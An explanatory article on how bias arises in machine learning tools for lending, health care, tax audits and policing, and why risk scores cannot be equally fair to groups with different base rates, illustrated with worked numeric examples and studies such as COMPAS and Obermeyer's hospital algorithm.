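# Bias, Incentives and Trust in Machine Learning Tools for High-Stakes Decisions

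## What are these tools, and what is the charge against them?

Machine learning tools for high-stakes decisions are programs that organisations use to score people and to decide, or help decide, what happens to them. In machine learning, software derives a rule from past cases instead of a programmer writing it. A decision is high-stakes when it strongly affects a person's liberty, income, health, housing, family or work. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) described such decisions as already common in lending and hiring, and spreading in pretrial detention, immigration detention, child maltreatment screening, public health and welfare eligibility.

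The word "tool" covers several different things. The oldest are fixed rules, such as conditions for a benefit that an official writes down and a computer applies. Most of the research is about predictive models, which estimate how likely a person is to default, reoffend or fall ill. Since about 2023, organisations have also used language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text, to summarise files, rank them or recommend a decision. A language model can rate an applicant even if nobody trained it on what happened to earlier applicants, which makes it harder to tell what the rating measures.

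### From past cases to a refusal

Joan, an invented applicant, is a care assistant who asks a regional bank for 9,000 dollars to replace her car. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool. The software company that sold the bank the tool is the vendor. Joan is the decision subject, and she will probably never hear the vendor's name.

The vendor starts with training data, such as records of 40,000 loans that the bank made over six years. Each record shows what the bank knew about the borrower at the time and what happened afterwards. Applicants the bank refused are missing, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It arises in the courts too, since a defendant jailed before trial cannot be re-arrested. Deciding what goes into a record is also partly a moral choice. US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after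 seven or ten years, depending on its type, even if it would still help to predict default.

Next, the vendor has to choose a target, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. The bank wants to know whether Joan is a reliable borrower. That quality is called the construct, and no database contains it, so the vendor picks something it can count, such as whether a borrower fell 90 days behind within two years. Someone who fell behind after an operation and later repaid the full debt then counts the same as someone who disappeared.

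The software now looks for the weights on each input that best separate the borrowers who defaulted from those who did not. With logistic regression, a standard and fairly simple kind of model, the result might look like this:

z = −3.0 + 0.6 × (missed payments in two years) + 4.0 × (share of income going to debts) − 0.02 × (months in current job)

risk of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Joan has missed two payments, spends 30% of her income on debts and started her job ten months ago. Her z is −3.0 + 1.2 + 1.2 − 0.2 = −0.8, which gives a risk of 31%. Larger models have thousands or millions of weights but produce the same kind of number. That number depends on which inputs the vendor included, so Joan's 31%, unlike her height, is not a fact about her alone. Mitchell and colleagues point out that person A can score higher than person B with one set of inputs and lower with another.

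The bank needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1,000 dollars and a default costs it 3,000. If p is the probability of default, lending is profitable on average when (1 − p) × 1,000 is more than p × 3,000, or when p is below 25%. Joan's score puts her risk at about 31%, so the bank refuses her, although about 69 of every 100 people with her score would repay if the scores are right. The calculation leaves out the harm to Joan, who needs a car to reach her clients.

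The bank could also have offered a longer loan at lower interest instead of refusing. Similarly, a court worried about missed hearings could send text-message reminders instead of detaining the defendant. Research on fairness usually considers only two options, such as granting or denying a loan, or releasing or detaining a defendant. A tool can pass every mathematical test of fairness even when neither option is good.

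### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the bank tests the tool by scoring 1,000 applicants, lending to all of them regardless of score, and waiting two years. In that time 150 people default, so the base rate (the share of the group in which the predicted outcome occurs) is 15%. As in medicine, "positive" here means that the tool predicted the bad outcome.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
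| Flagged (risk of 25% or more) | 90 true positives | 110 false positives | 200 |
| Not flagged | 60 false negatives | 740 true negatives | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Several different error rates come out of this one table, depending on what one divides by:

- The false positive rate is 110 / 850, or about 13%. This is the share of good borrowers whom the tool flagged.
- The false negative rate is 60 / 150, or 40%. This is the share of defaulters whom it missed.
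- Among the people it flagged, 110 / 200, or 55%, repaid.
- Overall accuracy is (90 + 740) / 1,000, or 83%.

The tool is less accurate than a rule that flags nobody, which is right about 850 people, or 85%. The bank will still want the tool, because lending to everyone earns it 850,000 − 450,000 = 400,000 dollars, while lending only to the 800 people the tool does not flag earns 740,000 − 180,000 = 560,000. The tool therefore brings in an extra 160,000 dollars, and 110 people who would have repaid go without a loan. The public cannot learn of either effect from the tool's accuracy alone.

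In ordinary use, the bank can never fill in the top row, because it refuses all 200 and cannot tell the 110 from the 90. The table also counts every wrongful refusal as equally bad, an assumption that Mitchell and colleagues find in most evaluations of predictive models. But being refused a loan for an education will probably change a person's life more than being refused a similar sum for a vacation home.

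### What "bias" means

A good deal of the argument about these tools goes wrong because people use one word for several things.

In statistics, bias is systematic error, meaning that estimates tend to miss in the same direction. It can come from the sample, as when loan records leave out everyone the bank refused, or from measurement. Immigrant communities, for example, have historically relied more on informal lending. Bank records omit the informal loans that people in these communities repaid, so the records understate how reliably these borrowers repay.

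In newspapers and much of the research on fairness, bias means that errors or outcomes differ between groups without a good reason. The best-known example is COMPAS, a risk tool for criminal defendants. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites the news organisation ProPublica's finding that COMPAS's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. A tool's error profile is its rate of each kind of error for each group.

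Even data that are representative and correct in every entry can reflect past injustice, which Mitchell and colleagues call societal bias. If employers long kept one group out of steady jobs, people in that group may in fact default on loans more often, and an accurate model will reproduce the difference. More careful measurement won't fix this, and there may be no technical remedy.

A tool can have any one of these without the others. A model fitted on boom years may understate everybody's risk by five points, a systematic error that affects all groups equally. A model may make more mistakes about twenty-year-olds, who have short credit histories, than about fifty-year-olds, even though its estimates are right on average for both and nobody has wronged the young. If a town's one large employer cheated its whole workforce for decades, a bank that serves only that town may hold accurate records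 showing similarly high risk for every group. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies AI bias differently, as systemic, statistical or human. Two documents that both report "bias" may therefore describe different faults.

### Where the charge comes from

Concern about unfair scoring is older than machine learning. Psychometricians have studied the fairness of mental and educational tests since the 1960s. Three books published between 2015 and 2018 did much to shape the current charge against machine learning tools.

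*The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015) is mainly about internet and finance companies. A black box can be a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, or a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. Pasquale, a law professor, argues that people now live with both, because firms record them in ever finer detail and they cannot find out what the firms do with the records. An analytics company may score a woman as an "unreliable" worker and never tell her. Pasquale calls this condition opacity and thinks it can be remedied. Firms maintain it by locking information away, invoking legal duties of secrecy, and answering requests for information with millions of pages. He accepts that some secrecy is justified and that his reforms would take time and money. His argument shows that outsiders often cannot tell whether a score is fair, but it does not show that the score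 is unfair. He writes that while search algorithms stay secret, it is "anyone's guess" whether the rankings serve users or the company.

*Weapons of Math Destruction* (O'Neil, 2016) makes a much stronger claim of actual harm. O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, gave that name to models that are opaque, operate at scale and do damage. Her opening case is Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in Washington, D.C., whose principal thought highly of her. Half of Wysocki's evaluation came from a model that estimated her effect on her pupils' test scores, and in 2011 the district fired her along with 205 others. Wysocki suspected that teachers at an earlier school had raised her pupils' scores by correcting their answer sheets, so that ordinary progress in her class looked like decline. Journalists found a high level of erasures at that school, but a district official called the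 evidence inconclusive and said Wysocki had been treated fairly.

The suspicion about the erasures may never be settled. O'Neil's other objection, which does not depend on it, is that the district had no way to learn whether the 206 people it fired were bad teachers. She sees a worse problem with a questionnaire that prisons use to predict reoffending. A high score can lead to a longer sentence, which makes it harder to find work after release. If the person then commits another crime, the prediction looks correct. This is a feedback loop, in which a tool's decisions shape the data that people later use to judge or retrain it.

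O'Neil objects only to some models. She praises the ones in baseball, which are open to inspection, which analysts update constantly, and whose goal of winning the players share. She also grants that the models she criticizes benefit some people, who get cheaper loans or shorter sentences. Her case rests on examples of harm, which cannot show whether the harms outweigh the benefits overall.

Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) examines three tools used in public services for the poor: an automated welfare system in Indiana, an algorithm in Los Angeles that ranks homeless people for scarce housing, and a model in the Pittsburgh area that tries to predict which children will suffer abuse or neglect. In Indiana, Omega Young, who was on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, told a call centre that she would miss a recertification appointment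 because of chemotherapy. According to New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse*, the message never reached the electronic system, which recorded a "failure to cooperate", and she lost her food stamps, her health cover and her transport to appointments. Young died on 1 March 2009, and Eubanks told NPR that Young's appeal succeeded the next day.

Indiana denied a million applications in three years, though some of those denials were presumably correct. The fault in Young's case also lay in a lost message and a harsh fixed rule, with no prediction involved. Pacific Standard's review, *How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor*, similarly objects that three case studies are few and that it is not always clear what part Eubanks thinks the technology played.

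### Three claims, and a reply

The critics' charge combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first, about inequity, is that tools that learn from biased data reproduce old disadvantages and make them harder to escape. The second, about incentives, is that what is profitable for the deployer or vendor is often not good for the people they judge, or for the public. O'Neil wrote of those who run commercial models that "their feedback is money". Incentives could diverge even where the data record no injustice. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) gives examples that have nothing to do with race or sex, such as a lender whose model underpredicts credit risk so that the lender can take on more debt, or a hospital whose model overpredicts heart attacks and so leads to costly over-testing.

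The remaining claim is that people should therefore limit their trust in these tools. This inference needs more support than it usually gets, because an unfair tool with a self-interested owner may still do better than whatever it replaced. Conversely, a tool with equal error rates and a well-meaning owner deserves no trust if it cannot predict anything, and Narayanan suspects this is true of many products for screening job applicants. Equal error rates also would not answer someone who thinks it is wrong to jail people for crimes that a model only predicts they will commit.

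Defenders reply that the loan officers, judges and managers who decide without such tools are biased too, so a flawed tool may still be the fairer choice. They add that an organisation can audit and correct a model more easily than a person. Even Narayanan, a critic, agrees that bias is easier to measure in one central automated system than in many scattered human decisions.

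## How does biased data turn into unequal decisions?

Biased data can lead to unequal decisions in several ways, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

### When the target misses the construct

The best-documented case is from US health care. Many health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial tools score patients to find those who most need a place. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, examined one widely used tool. They had access to its scores, inputs and prediction target, as well as the patients' medical records, which is unusual for outside researchers.

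The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

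The bias came from what the vendor had trained the tool to predict, which was how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year. The tool was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain this gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other reasons, such as trouble with transport or child care, doctors who treat Black patients differently, and patients' distrust of the health system. Whatever the reasons, a tool that predicted cost accurately would underestimate how sick Black patients were relative to White patients.

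Cost was a reasonable target to predict because the programmes exist partly to save money, sicker patients usually cost more, and insurers already have the cost data. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that both the choice of cost and the model itself would have passed a conventional validity check.

Two estimates of how much this mattered differ widely. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which a real tool would have to predict, so the researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table shows whom each model placed in the top 3%.

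| Target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is probably the better estimate of what a vendor could achieve. However, a model trained to predict illness finds fewer of the most expensive patients.

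When the researchers contacted the vendor, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The vendor and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper reports a plan to build the change into a later version of the product, but does not report that this was done.

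### When the records show where people looked

A police database contains the offences that police found out about. If two groups use drugs at the same rate but officers search one of them five times as often, the records will show roughly five times as much drug crime in that group. A model that predicts recorded crime or re-arrest will treat the difference in searching as a difference in behaviour.

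To measure this distortion, researchers need an estimate of the behaviour that does not come from the police. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug use in Oakland, California, by combining a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

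The estimate is rough because a national survey may not fit Oakland, some people hide their drug use from surveys, and police may arrest people far from where they live. Still, these problems seem unlikely to add up to a factor of 200. The police may not be responsible for the whole gap, because residents report many of the crimes in police databases and do so more readily in some places than in others. Lum and Isaac write that nobody knows how the two sources of distortion balance.

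Wrong labels can be hard to notice from a tool's overall performance. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies (2025)* describes experiments that used data on defendants scored by COMPAS and deliberately mislabelled cases in the disadvantaged group. With the original labels, a logistic regression had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two outcomes) of 0.67. This barely changed, to 0.68, when the experimenters mislabelled a fifth of the group's cases with one outcome. It dropped clearly only when they mislabelled most of those cases, falling to 0.58 at four fifths.

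### When some groups have thin files

Joan's bank lends when the risk of default is below 25%. Suppose 100 recent immigrants apply, of whom half have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk. If their credit files are full, the bank can tell the two halves apart, and it lends to the safer 50. If the files are nearly empty, the model gives everyone the group's average of 30%, and the bank refuses all 100. The scores are still calibrated, since 30% of these people would default. But the 50 safer borrowers miss out on loans because they had no way to show they were safer. Sparse data can also help a group. If the group's average risk were 20%, the bank would lend to everyone, including the riskier half.

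Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used data from the US mortgage market to test how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted later default. They linked credit reports for 50 million people to property records, data on lenders and a marketing file with demographic details. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. The AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others.

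Improving the model hardly changed the gap in Blattner and Nelson's tests. They trained a separate model for each group and gave the smaller groups more weight, in case existing models mostly fit the majority, and they used machine learning on hundreds of features of the credit reports. The content of the files mattered far more. Differences such as having few loans, a short history or only one type of credit, along with past defaults, explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no default on record. For some of them, default may simply be harder to predict.

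### When nobody saw the outcome

Selective labels, the missing outcomes of people whom earlier decisions screened out, can bias a model's risk estimates as well as shrink its data. Suppose 100 young defendants have identical files. Fifty came to court with a relative who promised to look after them, and 10% of this group would be re-arrested if released. The other fifty came alone, and 40% of them would be re-arrested if released. The judge released only those with a relative, a detail the files do not mention. A model trained on these records would estimate a 10% risk for all such defendants, although the average for the 100 is 25%. Testing the model on past releases would appear to confirm its estimate, because only the released defendants have recorded outcomes.

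The error can also favour a group that earlier decision-makers treated harshly. If loan officers approved women only when they seemed exceptionally reliable, the women in the records will have repaid unusually often, and a tool may underestimate the risk of other women who apply. Past discrimination therefore does not always show up in the data as a worse record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems (2025)* discusses the bail case in detail and finds the problem wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out.

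A grimmer version of this problem arises in medicine, where doctors may have to judge whether a patient's brain will recover after a cardiac arrest. If they withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy (2025)* warns that methods for filling in these missing outcomes rest on strong assumptions. If a hospital records deaths after withdrawal as failures to recover, a tool trained on those records will learn from the doctors' pessimism as well as the patients' biology. Its low scores may then encourage doctors to withdraw life support from more patients. A later paper on the same problem, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes (2026)*, argues that testing a tool only on patients with known outcomes is not enough, because they are not a random sample.

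### When other variables stand in for race or sex

Deleting race and sex from the data usually fails to prevent unequal decisions, because other inputs carry much of the same information.

Suppose a city has two groups of equal size, with recorded default rates of 20% for group A and 10% for group B. A lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 15%. If the model can use group membership, the lender refuses all of A and none of B. Suppose the lender then removes group membership from the data but keeps each applicant's neighbourhood. Of group A, 80% live in the north of the city, as do 20% of group B. The model estimates the risk of default at 18% in the north (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%) and 12% in the south. The lender now refuses everyone in the north, which means 80% of A and 20% of B. Most of the disparity remains, and the members of B who live in the north are now refused too, although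 the removal was meant to make lending fairer.

Most data that is useful for prediction has some connection with group membership, so deleting the neighbourhood too would still leave many such connections in place. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of parole decisions that use previous offences, which may reflect biased policing. Anyone who relies on deletion must either throw out nearly all the data or keep some that is biased.

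The hospital tool did not use race, and neither does the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, when it chooses whom to audit. But in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They used about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from tax year 2014, and found similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018. The researchers report a range because the IRS does not collect data on race, so they estimated it from names and addresses.

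Much of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a cash benefit for low-income workers. Audit selection for these claimants is largely automated. Black claimants were audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants, and the gap remained among people who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

The main explanation is the model's target. The IRS says that the model behind its main programme for these audits is designed to detect overclaimed refundable credits, meaning benefits the taxpayer was not entitled to. Black claimants' returns more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children, which produces this kind of error. The largest underpayments, though, came from people who hid so much business income that they seemed poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. In simulations, Elzayn and colleagues found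 that a model designed to find the most underreported tax of any kind would audit Black claimants at a lower rate than others and find more unpaid tax, but each audit would cost more. They suspect that the available inputs, such as proxies for child custody, also predict less well for Black taxpayers, but the evidence for that is weaker because the IRS keeps the details of its model confidential.

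### How a small gap becomes permanent

Feedback loops can make an error in the data persist or grow.

In credit, this happens slowly. People who cannot get loans do not build up a credit history, so they have thin files the next time they apply. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", borrowing a term that economists use when past unemployment causes further unemployment.

Suppose two police districts, A and B, have exactly the same amount of crime, but a past difference in patrols has left 60 recorded incidents in A and 40 in B. Each week the department sends its patrols to the district with more recorded incidents. They find ten incidents in whichever district they patrol, and nobody records crime in the other.

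| Weeks | Incidents in A | Incidents in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| 10 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 50 | 560 | 40 | 93% |

After a year, A looks like the source of nearly all the crime, even though every entry in the database is true. B's record cannot catch up because nobody is adding to it. If the department instead divided patrols in proportion to the record, it would record about six new incidents a week in A and four in B. The split would stay at 60 to 40, so the department would never learn that the two districts have equal crime.

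Lum and Isaac tested for this effect using the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and assumes, as earthquake models do, that one event temporarily raises the chance of another nearby. They ran it on Oakland's drug crime records for every day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups. They then assumed that extra patrols would lead police to record 20% more crime in the targeted places, and fed the additional crimes back into the algorithm. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other places grew steadily.

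In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out why using an urn model, an old tool from probability theory. The urn contains red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and an officer goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, someone adds another ball of the same colour.

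When the two districts have equal crime, the share of red balls settles on a random number drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts of red and black balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the final share will most likely lie between 50% and 70%, and watching for longer will not bring it to the correct 50%. Unequal crime makes the error worse. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, every patrol in the urn model eventually goes to the second district, although a fair division in proportion to crime would give it only about 52% of patrols.

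Real police departments also learn about crime from residents' reports, even in places without patrols. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to their model and found that they reduce the error but don't eliminate it. For the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, the correct division would send 56.7% of patrols to the busier one. An urn model updated only with crimes that officers discovered sent 100% there. If discoveries and residents' reports count equally, their formula gives about 60%, which is much closer, but this result depends on residents' reports reflecting the true crime rate everywhere.

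They propose a simple correction, in which the department leaves out of the training data a larger share of the incidents police discover in districts they visit more often. Suppose patrols spend 90 days in A and 10 in B and find one crime a day in each. The department drops 90% of the incidents from A and 10% of those from B, leaving 9 in each, so the training data show equal crime. A department could do this without changing the vendor's software. When the researchers filtered PredPol's inputs this way in simulation, its predictions hovered around the correct division, though with a lot of noise. They warn that the correction may not work if discovered and reported incidents do not track the true amount of crime, and there is considerable evidence that reported incidents do not.

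### What happened in the field

All of this evidence comes from simulations and mathematics. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, noted that Lum and Isaac did not have PredPol's predictions. A more serious objection is that departments mostly use such software for crimes that victims report, such as burglary, and not for drug arrests. In *HRDAG's FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias (2016)*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum answered that the Oakland data were a version of the department's crime reports, and that the article had described them loosely for a general audience. This only partly answers the objection, because police usually learn of drug offences by looking for them.

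*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses data from a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm that PredPol uses. Officers received a daily map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the algorithm or a human analyst chose that day's boxes, and the officers did not know which.

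The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the other days, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, from 33 to 61, 34 to 57 and 102 to 208 in the three divisions. The algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime, so arrests per crime were similar or lower.

This is good evidence that switching from an analyst to this algorithm did not quickly change whom the police arrested, but it is weak evidence about feedback. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries and car thefts, so arrests could not feed back into it. Analyst days and algorithm days also alternated within the same divisions, so any slow distortion of the records would have affected both. The analysts used for comparison may have been biased themselves. Brantingham and colleagues say that they cannot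 tell whether arrests were already biased, and that pessimism may be justified if a department trains the software on arrests or on offences that police have discretion to pursue. The number of arrests inside the boxes was also small, with only 20 arrests of White people across all the analyst days, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

Later evidence on predictive policing is mixed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation by Sankin and colleagues, which found that the PredPol software disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided White ones. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, which began using predictive software around 2018. It compared the software with hot spot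 policing, the older practice of sending officers to places with high past crime. Both methods developed bias through feedback. The predictive software was more accurate and less biased on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. With some models, White neighbourhoods received too many patrols. A city would therefore have to test its own data to find out whom a feedback loop would hurt.

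### What better data can repair

A bad target is often the easiest fault to fix if the deployer has already recorded something closer to the construct, as the hospital had with diagnoses and laboratory results. But the right construct can't be determined from data. For example, whether the IRS should pursue wrongly claimed credits or unpaid tax of every kind is a policy question, and the racial disparity depends heavily on the answer.

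Blattner and Nelson estimate that if better data on people with little credit history made credit scores equally precise for all groups, the gaps in mortgage approval would shrink by up to about 50%. The remaining gaps come from differences that more precise scores would not remove, including differences in default risk.

An institution can solve the problem of selective labels by making some decisions at random, where that is acceptable. The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers for research, and Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits to see what the ordinary selection misses. Joan's bank could likewise lend to a random tenth of the people its tool flags. In the earlier example, lending to all 200 flagged applicants would lose the bank 160,000 dollars, so lending to 20 of them would lose it about 16,000. The bank would learn how often it refuses people who would have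 repaid. A hospital cannot randomly decide whom to keep on life support. It can ask experts what they think would have happened if it had decided differently, but their answers are still opinions.

Records that measure enforcement are harder to repair because nobody recorded the missing behaviour. Surveys help fill the gaps for drug use and victims' reports help for burglary, but victims' reports are also incomplete. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where people seldom report crime. Residents there would get too little protection, a different harm from too many patrols.

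When a model can use stand-in variables, more data can make things worse, because each new input gives the model another way to reconstruct the race or sex data that the deployer deleted. Data on race or sex does help if the deployer keeps it out of the model and uses it only to check the model's decisions. Many deployers do not have this data and guess instead, usually from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits (2026)* tested this on linked voter and insurance records from North Carolina. The errors in the guesses varied with the racial composition and wealth of neighbourhoods, and such errors can hide a real disparity or create a false one. To deal with this problem, Elzayn and colleagues reported a range and checked their assumptions against taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other government records.

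## Can a risk score be equally fair to two groups?

Even with accurate records, a tool will usually make more mistakes of a given kind about one group than about another. The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, which rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The rating is based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. Judges in Broward County, Florida, used the rating mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

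### Two readings of the same data

In 2016, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives error rates for the 7,214 pretrial defendants with at least two years of follow-up. It counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as "higher risk". These are the results for the two largest groups:

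| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Re-arrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Re-arrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that error rates were the wrong measure (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*). It pointed instead to the last row, where a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica answered that while a judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely it is to be right, a defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know how likely he is to get a high score anyway.

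In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found that about 4% of the matches between scores and criminal records were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a bigger problem in the two-year dataset, which contained too many people who had been re-arrested. Correcting this lowers the overall re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes how reliable a high score looks. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the gap that started the dispute remains.

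### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. Her argument uses four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- p is the base rate, here the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses.
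- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

One equation links them:

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

The equation can be derived by counting people. Of 1,000 people, 1,000 × p reoffend, and the tool correctly flags 1,000 × p × (1 − FNR) of them. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV) / PPV, the number of wrong flags for each correct one, gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the 1,000 × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

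For example, a tool might have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Reoffenders missed | 150 | 90 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But it is more than twice as likely to flag a non-reoffender in group A. The only difference between the groups is the base rate of reoffending.

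A court could equalise the false positive rates if it let the tool miss a larger share of reoffenders in one group or let the PPVs differ. It could lower group A's false positive rate to 13% and keep the PPV at 0.7 by flagging only 150 of the group's 500 reoffenders, but the tool would then miss 70% of the reoffenders in A and 30% in B. If COMPAS had made both kinds of error about white defendants in Broward as often as it did about Black defendants, a higher-risk rating would have been right for 51% of the white defendants who received it and 63% of the Black defendants. Judges would then have had a reason to take the rating less seriously when the defendant was white.

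The harm from a false positive depends on what the court does with the score. Suppose everyone whom COMPAS rated higher risk spent 30 days in jail and everyone else went home. Among the people who were not re-arrested, Black defendants would have spent an average of 13.5 days in jail and white defendants 7. If a high score led to extra help instead of jail, the same gap in false positive rates would mean that more Black defendants got help they did not need. Chouldechova found that the gap persisted among people charged only with misdemeanours, including those with few prior offences, so it does not come just from defendants with long records.

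### The same conflict without a threshold

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It covers scores that estimate a probability, before anyone picks a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who get a score of 20%, 20% reoffend, and so on for every other score.
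- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. To see why, take groups A and B again. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. The two balance conditions mean that x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of reoffenders. This gives one equation for each group:

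500x + 500y = 500

700x + 300y = 300

The first equation gives y = 1 − x. Substituting that into the second gives 400x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every reoffender must therefore have a score of 100% and everyone else a score of 0%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be equivalent, so there would be other solutions. One is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but is useless for telling people apart.

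The proof does not depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to a judge's estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. How large a violation is acceptable is a practical question. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which models, especially more accurate ones, could often satisfy several measures with only small violations.

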